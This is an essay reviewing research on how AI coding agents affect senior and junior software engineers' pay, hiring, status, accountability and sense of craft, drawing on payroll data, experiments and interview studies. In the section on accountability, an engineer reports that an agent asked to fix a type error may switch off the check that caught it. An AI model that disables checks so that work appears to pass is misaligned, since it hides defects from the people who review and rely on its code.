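Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which need more expertise than others. Automation's effect on workers depends on which tasks it removes.

Suppose a job has four tasks that need expertise of levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, and, for simplicity, that the average, 2.5, determines who is qualified. If a machine takes over the level-4 task, the average falls to 2. More people can now do the job, so employment rises, and competition holds wages down or lowers them. If the machine takes over the level-1 task instead, the average rises to 3. Fewer people qualify, so those who do earn more, while employment stays level or falls. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) present the same two cases for a job that loses a quarter of its tasks. Productivity rises in both, so knowing that AI makes engineers more productive doesn't tell us whether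 they will be better off.

Autor and Thompson tested the model on past automation in the United States. Wages rose and employment fell where automation had removed inexpert tasks, and the reverse happened where it had removed expert tasks. This helps explain why office automation often cut the number of people in routine jobs while raising the pay of those who remained.

Whether a task counts as expert work depends on the job. Writing a routine function may be among the harder things a junior developer does and among the easiest things a staff engineer does. An agent that writes the function should therefore make the staff engineer's job more expert and better paid, and the junior's job easier to get but worse paid.

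Junior jobs, however, have become harder to get. Autor and Thompson distinguish the effect of expertise from the effect of how much work is left, and the second could explain this. If an agent takes over most of a junior's tasks, a company may give the rest to a senior engineer and not hire a junior. Their model also covers only pay and employment, not respect.

### Junior and senior hiring

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most discussed evidence on jobs, uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower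 than if it had kept pace with that of young people in the other occupations. In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same highly exposed occupations grew by about 10%. The shortfall among young workers came from reduced hiring, since they were no more likely to leave or lose their jobs than young workers elsewhere. Employment fell mainly where people used AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where they used it to support their own work, especially for older workers.

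Critics have proposed causes other than AI for the shortfall, such as the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and that the shortfall kept growing after rates had peaked. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link with AI weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this with payroll data.

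Other objections are stronger. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9. In the American Community Survey, a national survey, the gap was about 2 points for 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The exposed jobs were also losing ground to others before ChatGPT, after a boom early in the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as patterns, not proof that AI is the cause. These objections cast doubt on the size and cause of young workers' losses, but they give no reason to think that experienced workers are doing worse.

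*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) uses the experience that employers ask for in job advertisements instead of age. After ChatGPT's release, software vacancies requiring three years of experience or less fell by 14–15% relative to those requiring four or more. Employers also began to ask for more experience under the same job titles, and they put more weight on problem solving, communication and attention to detail in the remaining junior vacancies. Mechanical engineering showed no such shift.

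The fall was visible almost immediately, when ChatGPT could do only a small part of a junior developer's job, which is a reason for caution about its cause. Some employers may have acted on what they expected AI to do. Others were probably correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. The comparison with mechanical engineering does little to rule this out, because that field had no similar boom.

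Employers have continued to favour experience, whatever started the trend. *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a job-postings study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the charity Girls Who Code. Between early 2022 and early 2026, the share of software-developer postings asking for ten or more years of experience rose from 10.7% to 15.9%, while the share asking for two years or less fell from 19.3% to 14.1%. Median advertised pay rose from $137,000 to $173,000 for senior developers and from about $95,000 to $114,000 for entry-level ones. The ratio of senior to entry-level pay therefore rose from 1.44 to 1.52, a small move towards the last row of the table.

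In payroll data, however, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or exposure to AI, and the youngest software developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' for a time. This may be because companies stopped hiring their lowest-paid juniors, which would raise the average. Base pay also excludes bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a senior engineer's income. It is safer to conclude that seniors have held their position on pay than that they have pulled ahead.

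Senior engineers' share of job postings can also rise while the number of postings falls. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, found that software postings in the US had risen by almost 15% since Claude Code's launch in February 2025, and that senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026. But postings remained 27.5% below their level before the pandemic. By November 2026 the recovery seems to have lost momentum, since *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported that demand for engineers had stalled. Senior engineers are doing well compared with juniors, but one who loses a job may find fewer openings than in 2022.

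### Pay and pride

On this evidence, AI has so far done little harm to the material position of senior engineers as a group. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) offer an explanation in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They divide software work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering it, and argue that AI compresses only execution. In Anthropic's sessions, users similarly made about 70% of the planning decisions and the agent about 80% of the execution decisions. Employers are paying for experience, which helps with deciding and delivering.

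But many engineers took pride in execution, as Annie Vella argued, and outsiders have come closest to matching them there. In Claude Code sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Managers did slightly better than the software professionals. These figures overstate how close outsiders have come, because an accountant's script and a change to a bank's payment system each count as one success. Even so, Anthropic concluded that a coding background now matters less to programming successfully.

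In Autor and Thompson's terms, an agent that writes the code has removed a less expert part of the senior engineer's job and so made her expertise scarcer. She may not have seen that part as less expert, especially if she spent twenty years getting good at it and her colleagues first admired her for it. Her salary can rise even as the finance department stops asking her to write its software.

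## Does fear of losing rank make people oppose AI?

An experiment can test whether expecting to lose standing makes people dislike AI. The researcher changes how much standing people have to lose, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether their view of AI changes. Researchers can use a survey to find people who dislike AI and also expect it to lower their standing, but they can't tell from the survey whether the expectation caused the dislike.

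SimanTov-Nachlieli (2024) ran five experiments in *More to Lose* to test whether people who outperform their peers are less willing to see a powerful AI tool introduced. In all five, she described the tool as easy to use, very good at the task and open to everybody, so participants had little reason to object to its quality. She measured what they thought of the tool without having them use it.

### Rank and support for a shared AI tool

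In the first study, 209 business students estimated the weights of ten people from photographs. A computer then told each student, at random, that their performance was "high" or "average" compared with the other participants. Next, the students read that an AI system might join the second round, where anyone could use its estimates, and rated how far they supported this. Those told "high" were less supportive, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. When asked whether they would add the AI if it were up to them, 24% of the students told "high" said no, compared with 11% of those told "average".

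No money depended on the task, so the students weren't protecting their income. They explained their answers in their own words. Of the roughly 26 high-ranked students who said no, 27% gave a reason to do with losing their lead. One was "already among the best" and did not want "the bad ones to be good". Another 23% cited confidence in their own ability. The answers about losing a lead are the most direct statements of a status motive in the five studies, but they come from only about seven students.

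A top performer might also reject AI because she doesn't think she needs it, and the second study tested that reason separately from rank. It recruited 810 US employees through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They all did the same task and were then told, at random, that their accuracy was 80% or 60% and that their rank was high or average. They read that the AI was right 90.5% of the time, so all of them stood to gain from it, and that the organisers would leave it out unless enough people recommended it. High rank lowered the average recommendation from 7.49 to 6.88 on a nine-point scale, about twice the effect of high accuracy, which lowered it from 7.34 to 7.04. SimanTov-Nachlieli found the same pattern among 400 UK employees who already used AI at work at least once a week.

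In the third study, 395 US employees rated whether they expected the AI to worsen or improve their standing relative to others, and how confident they were in their own estimates and in the AI's. Some read that any bonus would depend on how they did compared with others, and the rest that it would depend only on their own performance.

High-ranked participants supported the AI 0.76 points less than average-ranked ones. They were more worried about their standing and more confident in themselves relative to the AI, and people who scored higher on either measure supported the AI less. SimanTov-Nachlieli estimates that expected loss of standing accounted for 0.39 points of the gap and self-confidence for 0.28, together almost all of it. The gap appeared under both bonus schemes, which suggests that people cared about more than money, although the bonus turned out to be only 20 cents.

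In the fourth study, 619 US employees each described a task in their own job that an AI tool might help with. One group had to choose a task on which they were among the high performers, and the other a task on which they were average. The tasks included checking online orders for fraud and rewriting database code in Python. High performers were again less supportive, but only by about a quarter of a point.

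In the fifth study, 892 US employees imagined being programmers at a company that was considering an AI coding tool. Some read that the tool was likely to change how programmers ranked against each other, and the others read that it wasn't. The table shows average support for the AI tool in all five studies, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. The last column shows the gap between the groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary.

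| Study | Where rank came from | High-ranked | Average-ranked | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random feedback | 4.92 | 5.39 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Random feedback | 5.33 | 5.81 | 0.35 |
| 3 | Random feedback | 5.18 | 5.94 | 0.47 |
| 4 | A real task from their own job | 5.15 | 5.39 | 0.17 |
| 5, ranks likely to change | An imagined job | 5.48 | 5.82 | 0.30 |
| 5, ranks likely to stay the same | An imagined job | 5.91 | 5.62 | −0.27 |

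A gap of 0.3 standard deviations is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the average-ranked person would be more supportive about 58% of the time. The gap was smallest when people thought about their real work, though SimanTov-Nachlieli suggests the variety of tasks they described may have made the result less clear.

Every group in the table was also on the favourable side of neutral. High rank made people less enthusiastic about AI but didn't, on average, turn them against it. In the third study, high-ranked participants averaged about 3.6 on the seven-point measure of expected loss of standing, and average-ranked ones about 2.9. Both groups leaned towards expecting the AI to improve their standing, but the high-ranked expected to gain less.

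### Testing the motive directly

The third and fourth studies used mediation analysis to test whether high rank lowered support for AI by making people expect to lose standing. The weakness is that the studies assigned rank at random, but not how much participants worried about losing standing. Someone who already disliked AI might agree that it would harm her standing because she would agree with anything bad about it. Her answers would then link worry about standing to opposition, even if the worry had no effect on her.

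The fifth study avoided this problem with a moderation-of-process design, in which the researcher measures the suspected motive and also tries to switch it off for some participants. If the motive produces the effect, the effect should disappear for them.

Half of the imaginary programmers read that some employees at other companies had benefited more than others from the tool, so rankings were likely to change. The other half read that all employees had benefited equally, so rankings were unlikely to change. High performers in the first group supported the tool less than average performers did, as in the earlier studies, but those in the second group supported it more. The messages were assigned at random, so an existing dislike of AI can't explain the difference. This is the strongest evidence that concern about rank can make people less supportive of AI.

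However, the experiment may have changed more than whether people expected to keep their rank. A top performer who reads that everybody benefited equally learns that her rank is safe, but also that the tool helps people as good as she is. If she reads that some people benefited more than others, she may suspect that it won't help her much. High performers' support was 0.43 points higher when ranks looked safe, but some of that difference could come from expecting the tool to be more useful to them. A cleaner test would tell all top performers to expect the same gain and vary only how much their colleagues would gain.

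Average performers reacted in the opposite way. Their support was 0.20 points lower when they learned that rankings would stay the same. SimanTov-Nachlieli suggests that they may have lost interest in a tool that wouldn't help them catch up. If so, average performers care about rank too, but the chance to move up makes them more supportive of AI.

### Protecting rank as a remedy

The fifth study suggests that managers could reduce opposition by reassuring strong performers that AI won't cost them their position. SimanTov-Nachlieli proposes testing this on employees who face a real rollout. But employers may find it hard to promise this honestly, because studies of developers conflict on whether juniors or seniors gain more from AI. If the tools narrow the gap between strong and weak engineers, the seniors will notice that the promise was false.

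Manmohan Aseri, a business researcher at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues studied workplaces where employees compete for bonuses. When a company trains an AI on its best employees' methods and gives it to everybody, those employees can lose their advantage and may put in less effort, according to Maryland Smith's *AI Adoption Can Backfire* (2026), the business school's summary of the research. The AI's advice can then get worse too, because it depends on them.

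Aseri proposes limiting the AI so that it helps weaker employees without letting them overtake the stars. He thinks guaranteed pay doesn't work because it reduces the competition that motivates people. He also suggests that only the people who trained the AI should benefit from it at first. These measures would keep the promise of a stable ranking, but weaker employees and the company would lose some of the tool's benefits. Aseri's stars are also protecting their bonuses, and they respond by working less hard, not by opposing AI. His results are therefore better evidence about material interest than about status.

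### Losing to colleagues and losing to a machine

In two German experiments, people who felt more threatened by a machine were also more willing to work with it, the opposite of what the status hypothesis predicts (Grundke, 2023, *Head and Heart*, doctoral thesis in psychology).

In the first experiment, 104 students solved word puzzles over a video call alongside a small humanoid robot. The students were told that whoever contributed more would get priority in a raffle for €25. They then read a randomly assigned message saying that either they or the robot had produced 80% of the solutions. Those who had supposedly lost to the robot felt their status was more threatened, scoring 3.64 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.56 for those who had supposedly won. This gap of 0.89 standard deviations is far larger than any in SimanTov-Nachlieli's studies.

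But losing didn't make the students significantly less willing to work with the robot, and it didn't affect how well they did on the later puzzles. Students who felt more threatened were slightly more willing to work with the robot (a correlation of 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

Grundke wondered whether the students had just found the robot cute, so the second experiment used an AI without a body and 589 adults from an online panel. As in the first experiment, losing to the AI made people feel more threatened, though the effect was smaller, and people who felt more threatened were more willing to work with it (0.27). People were also more willing to work with the AI when it had beaten them.

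Her explanation is that a machine that wins is also useful. People's willingness to work with the AI had a correlation of 0.68 with how useful they rated it, compared with 0.27 for how threatening they found it. By a rough calculation from the published correlations, controlling for usefulness reduces the correlation between threat and willingness to about 0.13. That is weak but still positive, whereas the status hypothesis predicts a negative correlation.

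The two sets of experiments involved different rivals, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. SimanTov-Nachlieli's participants risked losing their lead over other people. The AI was equally good whatever their rank, so its usefulness couldn't explain why participants of different rank responded differently. Grundke's participants lost to the machine itself, and a better machine was both more threatening and more helpful.

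Grundke asked people whether they would work with the machine themselves, while SimanTov-Nachlieli asked whether everybody should have it. Someone can want a tool for themselves but not for their colleagues. If the status motive works this way, senior engineers might use coding agents every day and still argue against giving them to every team. Usage data would then miss most of the effect, and researchers would have to study internal arguments over rollouts. But neither researcher asked the same people both questions, so this is only a possible reading.

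### Threats to skill and competence

People may fear losing more than rank. In *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of a single organisation and measured four threats separately: changes to their work, loss of control over it, loss of skills and expertise, and loss of status and position. They then tested which of these threats were associated with whether employees used AI, how often they used it and how long they had used it.

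Fear of losing status was associated with about 10% lower odds of using AI, but the margin of error ran from 21% lower to 2% higher, so there may be no effect. People with this fear also seemed to use AI less often and to have used it for less time, but these differences weren't statistically significant either. Fear of losing skills predicted almost nothing. The clearest predictor of whether people used AI was having a job that needed a variety of skills, followed by having the freedom to decide how to do it. All the threats and job features together explained only 3–4% of the differences in how often people used AI and how long they had used it.

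Senior employees in the survey were less afraid of losing status than junior ones. On a five-point scale, this fear averaged 2.14 among people with ten or more years of experience and 2.38 among those with less than one year. Directors averaged 1.84 and analysts 2.31. This goes against the status hypothesis, which predicts more fear among senior employees. But a director's status may depend less on technical skill than a staff engineer's does, and the survey doesn't report results for engineers separately.

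As with the developer surveys, these links could be causal in either direction. Employees who felt that AI had added to their tasks had been using it for longer, and the most likely reason is that using AI had changed their work. Similarly, people might stop fearing for their status after using AI for a while.

AI can also make people doubt themselves when no colleague is watching. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 US workers to imagine preparing a client presentation with help from either a colleague or ChatGPT, which they either had or had not asked for. Workers who received unrequested help from ChatGPT felt about a quarter of a standard deviation more threatened than those who had asked for it. Those who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or to use the tool in future.

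Uninvited help from a colleague had a stronger effect, about 0.8 standard deviations. But when workers had asked for help, they found it more threatening from ChatGPT than from a colleague. Harari and Amir's explanation is that people find a colleague's help easier to accept because they expect to return the favour, which they don't expect to do with a machine.

In a second experiment, 571 workers imagined an AI assistant built into their presentation software. It either offered to help and waited for an answer, or produced a draft without asking. Both were more threatening than help on request, and offering first was not significantly less threatening than drafting without asking.

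This is identity threat, not status threat, but it could still matter to engineers, since some coding tools offer suggestions as they type. Harari and Amir suspect that the threat could be greater in tasks that need specialised expertise, such as programming, than in presentations, but they didn't test this. They asked people what they would do in an imagined situation, and their evidence that threat lowered acceptance comes from mediation analysis, which has the weakness described above.

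Researchers use the word "threat" for quite different things, so a high score on one scale may not mean a high score on another.

| Research | What the scale measures | An example | People with higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimanTov-Nachlieli | Losing ground to colleagues | AI would "worsen my standing relative to others" | Supported AI less |
| Grundke | Being outranked by a machine | "Soon, this robot will have higher status at work than I will have" | Were more willing to work with it |
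| Reich and colleagues | Losing status or position in the organisation | Concern about professional identity | Used AI slightly less, or no less |
| Harari and Amir | Doubting one's own ability | "This helper makes me question my competence" | Were less willing to accept help |

Only the first of these scales closely matches the claim about senior engineers, and it has two statements. In the study of real work tasks, people's answers to the two statements didn't agree very well with each other. SimanTov-Nachlieli got the same results with the "worsen" statement alone.

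### Reluctance without a threat to rank

People can also become reluctant about AI for reasons that have little to do with rank. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed each of 2,000 managers in the US and the UK one of three roughly two-minute videos. The first covered research on how AI raises productivity, the second covered research on how it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

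The video about job losses reduced managers' intentions to adopt AI and to argue for it by 0.4–0.5 standard deviations, compared with the neutral video. About two in three managers who saw it had weaker intentions than the neutral group's average. The productivity video made no difference on average, probably because most managers were already optimistic about AI.

That matches the largest of SimanTov-Nachlieli's gaps and exceeds the others, although the comparison is rough because the people and the questions differed. The video was about employment, not rank, so worry about jobs can make people at least as reluctant as worry about standing can. Reluctance alone doesn't show which worry caused it.

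The managers may have feared for their own jobs or worried about their teams, and the experiment can't separate the two. The same video also reduced their plans to hire, so they weren't simply choosing people over machines. Merritt and colleagues think the video made them prefer to keep things as they were.

The experiment closest to technical work, *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* (Allen and Choudhury, 2022), studied 154 IT support staff with up to 15 years of experience at a large Indian technology company. Part of their job was resolving "help tickets", or reports of technical problems from other employees. The company had more than 7,000 sets of instructions for fixing these problems, and finding the right one could take half an hour. A new machine learning tool suggested instructions for each ticket and could then carry them out automatically. Its top suggestion was right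 about 90% of the time.

Each person resolved four tickets by hand and, in most cases, the same four with the tool. Only people with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. The least experienced did worse with it, and the most experienced did about the same. The tool's records showed that both of these groups had often ignored correct suggestions.

The researchers then interviewed participants to find out why. The least experienced couldn't tell whether a suggestion was right. The most experienced believed they understood the company's complicated systems better than the tool did, and felt more responsible for anything that might go wrong if they accepted its advice. These veterans turned down help that would have worked, as the status hypothesis would predict. But the participants said they didn't feel their jobs were under threat and were glad to hand over menial tasks.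 Allen and Choudhury note that threats to professional identity weren't a noticeable feature of this workplace.

The veterans might not have admitted to a status motive in an interview, or even been aware of one. Still, accountability is a plausible reason for their caution, and Stack Overflow also cited it to explain experienced developers' distrust. Concern for reputation could even produce the opposite pattern. In the economic model in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024), less skilled workers override a better algorithm to avoid looking unskilled.

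### Would senior engineers react in the same way?

None of these experiments recruited senior software engineers. SimanTov-Nachlieli's fifth study asked employees in general to imagine being programmers. Allen and Choudhury's participants did real technical work, but in IT support, and the study did not vary their rank. METR's trial did use experienced open-source developers, but it measured how fast they worked, not how they felt about their standing.

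Guessing weights from photographs lets a researcher assign rank at random, which is impossible with twenty years of experience. But rank that someone received a minute ago isn't part of their identity. SimanTov-Nachlieli argues that the low stakes probably led her to underestimate the effect. She may be right, because an engineer whose colleagues have brought her their hardest bugs for twenty years has much more to lose than a student with one piece of good feedback.

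There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect among engineers. In the weight-guessing studies, a participant's whole standing rested on one task, and the AI could do that task for everybody. A senior engineer's standing rests on more than writing code, so a coding tool would equalise only part of it. SimanTov-Nachlieli also distinguishes ranking above one's peers from having expertise. Her results are about people who are ahead of their colleagues, and some engineers with decades of practice are not ahead of theirs.

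The imaginary coding tool was also much less capable than the agents of late 2026. It wrote basic code so that programmers could concentrate on more complex work, which is fairly flattering to top programmers. An agent that takes over some of the complex work might worry them more. Since most developers already use agents, first impressions of an untried tool also matter less than they once did.

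The most important difference between SimanTov-Nachlieli's experiments and the situation of real engineers is the quality of the AI. She told her participants that the tool was excellent, which allowed her to isolate the effect of rank. Among real engineers, a large part of the disagreement is about whether the tools are good enough. Her experiments therefore show that concern about rank can reduce support even for an excellent tool, but they don't measure how much of the actual opposition comes from that concern.

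A company about to give its engineers a new agent could learn more by randomly assigning its staff engineers to read either research in which juniors gained most from AI or research in which experienced developers did. Both kinds of research exist, so the company wouldn't have to deceive anybody. It could then ask the engineers whether every team should have the agent, and check usage records for how much they used it themselves.

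## What do senior engineers say about their own reactions?

SimanTov-Nachlieli's experiments suggest that people who outrank their peers are slightly less keen on AI, but she didn't recruit senior engineers. Several other teams have asked engineers directly about their reactions. The seniors complained mainly that they have to answer for code they didn't write and that they enjoy their work less. Very few said they feared losing their colleagues' respect.

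That counts against the status hypothesis. How much depends on whether people report their own motives accurately, a problem researchers were already struggling with in the earliest of these studies.

### One company in 2023

Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn (2024), in *Generative AI in the Software Engineering Domain*, studied a mid-sized American company that sells software for monitoring IT systems. They surveyed 35 engineers in May and June 2023 and then interviewed 11, including five seniors with more than five years' experience. ChatGPT was about six months old, and the company's legal department had told staff not to put anything proprietary into it. The findings are now dated: of the 28 survey respondents whose use the paper breaks down by seniority, 13 had never used generative AI.

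The researchers used self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel competent, act on their own decisions and feel connected to others. Juniors liked the speed of AI but worried that it would keep them from learning to solve problems themselves. Seniors' sense of competence did not seem to be threatened in the same way. They were more bothered about responsibility, because they expected to have to catch the bad advice AI gave juniors. Each group also felt that the other was drifting away. Juniors thought seniors were stuck in their routines, and seniors thought juniors used the tools carelessly.

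If AI mainly threatened the people with the most expertise to lose, the seniors should have been the ones worrying about their competence. Schmitt and colleagues nevertheless interpreted the seniors' doubts about AI as a way of protecting their identity. Their main example is an engineer with more than twelve years' experience, the only one of the five seniors who didn't use AI. This engineer said of the company's work, "We don't need random things created", which the researchers took as a defence of an existing identity. They also listed worries about data security among the ways seniors dealt with a threat to their competence. They classed it as deflection when another senior was "not super worried" because the AI wasn't writing the functions that this engineer was responsible for.

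### Reading denial as defence

On this interpretation, an engineer who says AI threatens her skills is under threat, and one who says it doesn't is defending herself against the threat. Because the interpretation fits every possible answer, no answer could show that a senior engineer feels secure, and none can support the interpretation.

People sometimes play down what frightens them, so the interpretation may be right about some of these engineers, but we can't tell which ones from the interviews.

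The survey in the same paper suggests a simpler explanation for the worry about data. Thirteen of 15 seniors feared that other parties would get hold of what they typed into an AI tool, but so did all 11 juniors. Their employer's lawyers evidently feared it too. We also don't need a theory of identity to assess the non-user's argument that AI wouldn't free up much senior time. This engineer estimated that seniors spend 10–15% of the year mentoring juniors. If AI cut this to 5%, the engineer argued, it would take 20 seniors to save one person's work. That is correct if seniors now spend 10% (20 × 5% = 100%), but if they spend 15%, ten seniors would be enough. The estimate may be wrong, but anyone with the company's timesheets could check it.

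Researchers could avoid the problem by deciding before the interviews which answers would count as evidence against status threat, and by hiding each speaker's seniority from the people who classify the answers.

Another option is to compare tasks. Suppose an engineer is proud of her database design and finds writing tests tedious, and a tool performs equally well on both when measured. If she rates the tool much lower at database design, pride may be affecting her judgement. There is some evidence that tasks differ enough for this comparison to work. In a survey of 481 programmers cited in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026), people were least willing to hand over the activity they enjoyed most, writing new features. But someone can be unwilling to hand over a task without believing that the tool does it badly.

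Following the same engineers over time would also help. If an engineer still doubts the tool after repeatedly watching it do the job well, that doubt is hard to explain as a judgement about the tool.

Researchers can also show people the interpretation and ask whether they recognise it. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, 12 of the 21 interviewees read a 15-page report of the findings and mostly agreed with it. One said that people had talked about some of it in the corridors and at lunch, but had never confronted it openly. This check can correct a misreading, but it can't reveal a motive that people don't know they have.

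### What later studies found

Schmitt and colleagues studied people who had barely begun to use chatbots. The 21 interviews just mentioned took place in 2026 at a Danish software company with 1,200 employees, whose products support public health, government and tax services. The company had begun introducing AI tools about a year earlier. Nineteen interviewees had worked in the industry for ten years or more, and the median experience was 20 years. Ten were software engineers, and the rest were architects, testers and managers.

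Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, worked with ten senior and ten junior engineers from a range of companies. The seniors had at least five years of full-time experience and at least one year in a senior, staff or lead post. Five seniors helped design a realistic debugging task, which the juniors then attempted with an AI agent. The other five reviewed the juniors' code and their prompts to the agent. All 20 also gave interviews about their own work.

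Russo (2026), in *Out of Place in My Own Work*, interviewed 21 software engineers in different roles and organisations about what he calls displacement, meaning the ways in which AI unsettles engineers' sense of craft, identity and belonging. He identified six dimensions:

- how engineers justify and adopt AI's solutions
- shifts in professional identity
- tensions with ethical and professional standards
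- disrupted focus
- changes in recognition and collaboration within teams
- loss of meaning, and doubts about staying in the profession for the long term

Only recognition is plainly about status. A typology like this shows that an experience occurs, but not how common it is.

The table sorts what seniors reported in the other three interview studies.

| Reported loss | Schmitt and colleagues, five seniors | *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, ten software engineers | Feng and colleagues, ten seniors |
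|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of accountability | Yes, for juniors' mistakes | All ten | Five |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Four, because of pressure from their companies |
| Loss of enjoyable work | No | All ten | No, only juniors |
| Fear of losing skill | No, only for juniors | Several | Mostly for juniors |
| Loss of respect | Not in interviews, but some seniors in the survey feared looking less skilled | Hardly, though testers raised it | No |

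Accountability and control come up in all three studies. Loss of enjoyable work is the main theme in the Danish study, but the seniors in the other two did not mention it.

### Answering for the machine's code

One senior engineer at the Danish company had to make notifications work on both Android phones and iPhones and had no idea how. He stopped dreading the next day's work because he knew Claude would analyse the problem and propose solutions, but he was left asking, "Can I stand behind it?" A colleague checked AI's output line by line because he was accountable for it, and felt he worked harder with AI than without it. Another said the work would go a lot faster if engineers weren't responsible for the code.

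The company unintentionally made this worse. It hadn't finished writing its rules on AI and trusted employees by default, so engineers had to work out for themselves what was allowed and take the blame if they got it wrong. Some people avoided AI altogether for that reason.

Half of the seniors in Feng and colleagues' study raised similar concerns. A senior engineer with 13 years' experience described reviewers so tired from the amount of generated code that they approve changes they should have stopped. Another said that an agent told to fix a type error (a mismatch between kinds of data) may switch off the check that found it. A beginner might accept that as a fix.

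This complaint fits the status hypothesis badly. A senior engineer who worries about approving bad code assumes that colleagues still rely on her judgement, which is almost the opposite of fearing that it has lost its value. Concern for reputation may still play a part, because approving a disastrous change is embarrassing. But that concern would lead engineers to review AI's work carefully whether or not AI had made anyone else more skilled. The veterans in Allen and Choudhury's study of IT support gave a similar reason for ignoring a tool that was usually right.

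### Control over the work

Control involves both the tool and the employer. The senior engineers in Feng and colleagues' study mostly kept control of the tool on work they knew well. They started with a plan, gave the AI small pieces of it, and insisted that its changes be short enough to read. One advised colleagues to hand over whatever they disliked, such as writing tests, and keep whatever they found fun.

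The participants had less say over whether to use AI. Sixteen of the 20 said their companies actively encouraged it, and four seniors and two juniors described a subtle loss of agency when management pushed them to use it. The Danish company didn't make AI compulsory, but it rated employees on a five-level scale of "AI maturity", from novice to fully agentic work, and wanted them to move up. One test manager thought people were using AI out of fear, because they saw news of layoffs elsewhere and their own employer was measuring them.

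In the survey by Mali and colleagues, people also felt they had less control over their code when working with AI. Between June and September 2026, 48 people who program with AI rated 26 statements about their work on a five-point scale, once for working with AI and once for working without it. Their agreement that they controlled the design and architecture of their code averaged 4.54 without AI and 3.38 with it.

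### Losing the craft

All ten software engineers at the Danish company described losing some of their professional identity and job satisfaction. One had worked hard to learn to move around a codebase quickly and had been proud of it, but the skill no longer mattered much. Another said that writing code was "sort of who I was", and that he now prompted an AI and read what it wrote.

These remarks are the best evidence that AI can unsettle an experienced engineer's identity, but the figure of ten out of ten is weaker than it looks because the researchers counted anyone who mentioned a loss at least once, however mild. One of the ten was a junior engineer with two years' experience, so the loss wasn't confined to people with long careers. The paper also attributes nearly the same remark, that the finished product no longer felt like the speaker's own work, to two different engineers, so the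 quotations need some care.

The researchers think loss of craft identity depends on "agency displacement", the extent to which AI takes over the activities in which a person exercises skill and judgement. That would explain why only one of the three architects and none of the three testers reported such a loss. If they are right, a person's role matters more than seniority, but with so few people the comparison is only suggestive.

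Surveys show a similar loss of absorption in the work. In Mali and colleagues' study, agreement with a statement about entering "a deep focus state where time passes unnoticed" fell from 4.25 without AI to 3.02 with it. Averaged over all 26 statements, people with at least five years' experience rated work with AI 0.64 points lower than work without it, while less experienced people rated it 0.10 points lower. The difference was 0.92 points for the eight people with 15 years or more.

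This is less direct evidence that veterans lose more than it appears, because the average mixes very different things. It counts searching through documentation and stepping through code with a debugger as good things to do, though many engineers would happily do less of both. The less experienced group had only 14 people, and the researchers couldn't establish which statements the two groups answered differently. They also decided to compare the groups only after collecting the data.

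Annie Vella, whose essay gave the identity hypothesis its present name, worked with Blincoe on *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), which surveyed engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. The 95 people who completed both questionnaires mostly said they spent less time writing code, and over the six months their effort shifted from creating code towards checking it. Both times, 84% felt that AI had made them more productive. But the share who said AI had worsened their concentration, mental effort or the speed of feedback on their work rose from 14% to 27%, or from about 13 people to about 26. The average ratings of concentration and mental effort didn't change significantly, and the rating of feedback improved, so the decline affected a minority.

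All these losses concern identity or enjoyment, not status.

### Keeping the skill alive

Some experienced engineers at the Danish company were afraid of forgetting how to program. The one who had identified himself with writing code began each day by coding without AI, and wondered whether he would still be any good if he lost access to the tools. Others also set aside time for manual coding. Their reasons were mostly practical, such as staying able to judge the AI's output or to work without it. Losing skill could eventually make others respect them less, but they didn't give that as a reason.

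In the other two studies, seniors worried more about other people's skills. One staff engineer complained to Feng and colleagues that juniors kept asking for help with things that didn't work, without offering any theory of what might be wrong.

### Where respect comes up

The senior engineer in that complaint is getting too many questions. If seniors' standing depends on colleagues bringing them hard problems, the status hypothesis implies that they would complain about getting too few. Some evidence suggests that engineers do consult each other less. Mali and colleagues found that agreement with a statement about talking through technical problems with colleagues fell from 4.00 without AI to 3.06 with it. Yet the seniors in Feng and colleagues' study didn't complain about losing these conversations, and some had encouraged the change. One junior recalled a mentor who finished by saying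 that further questions could go to ChatGPT.

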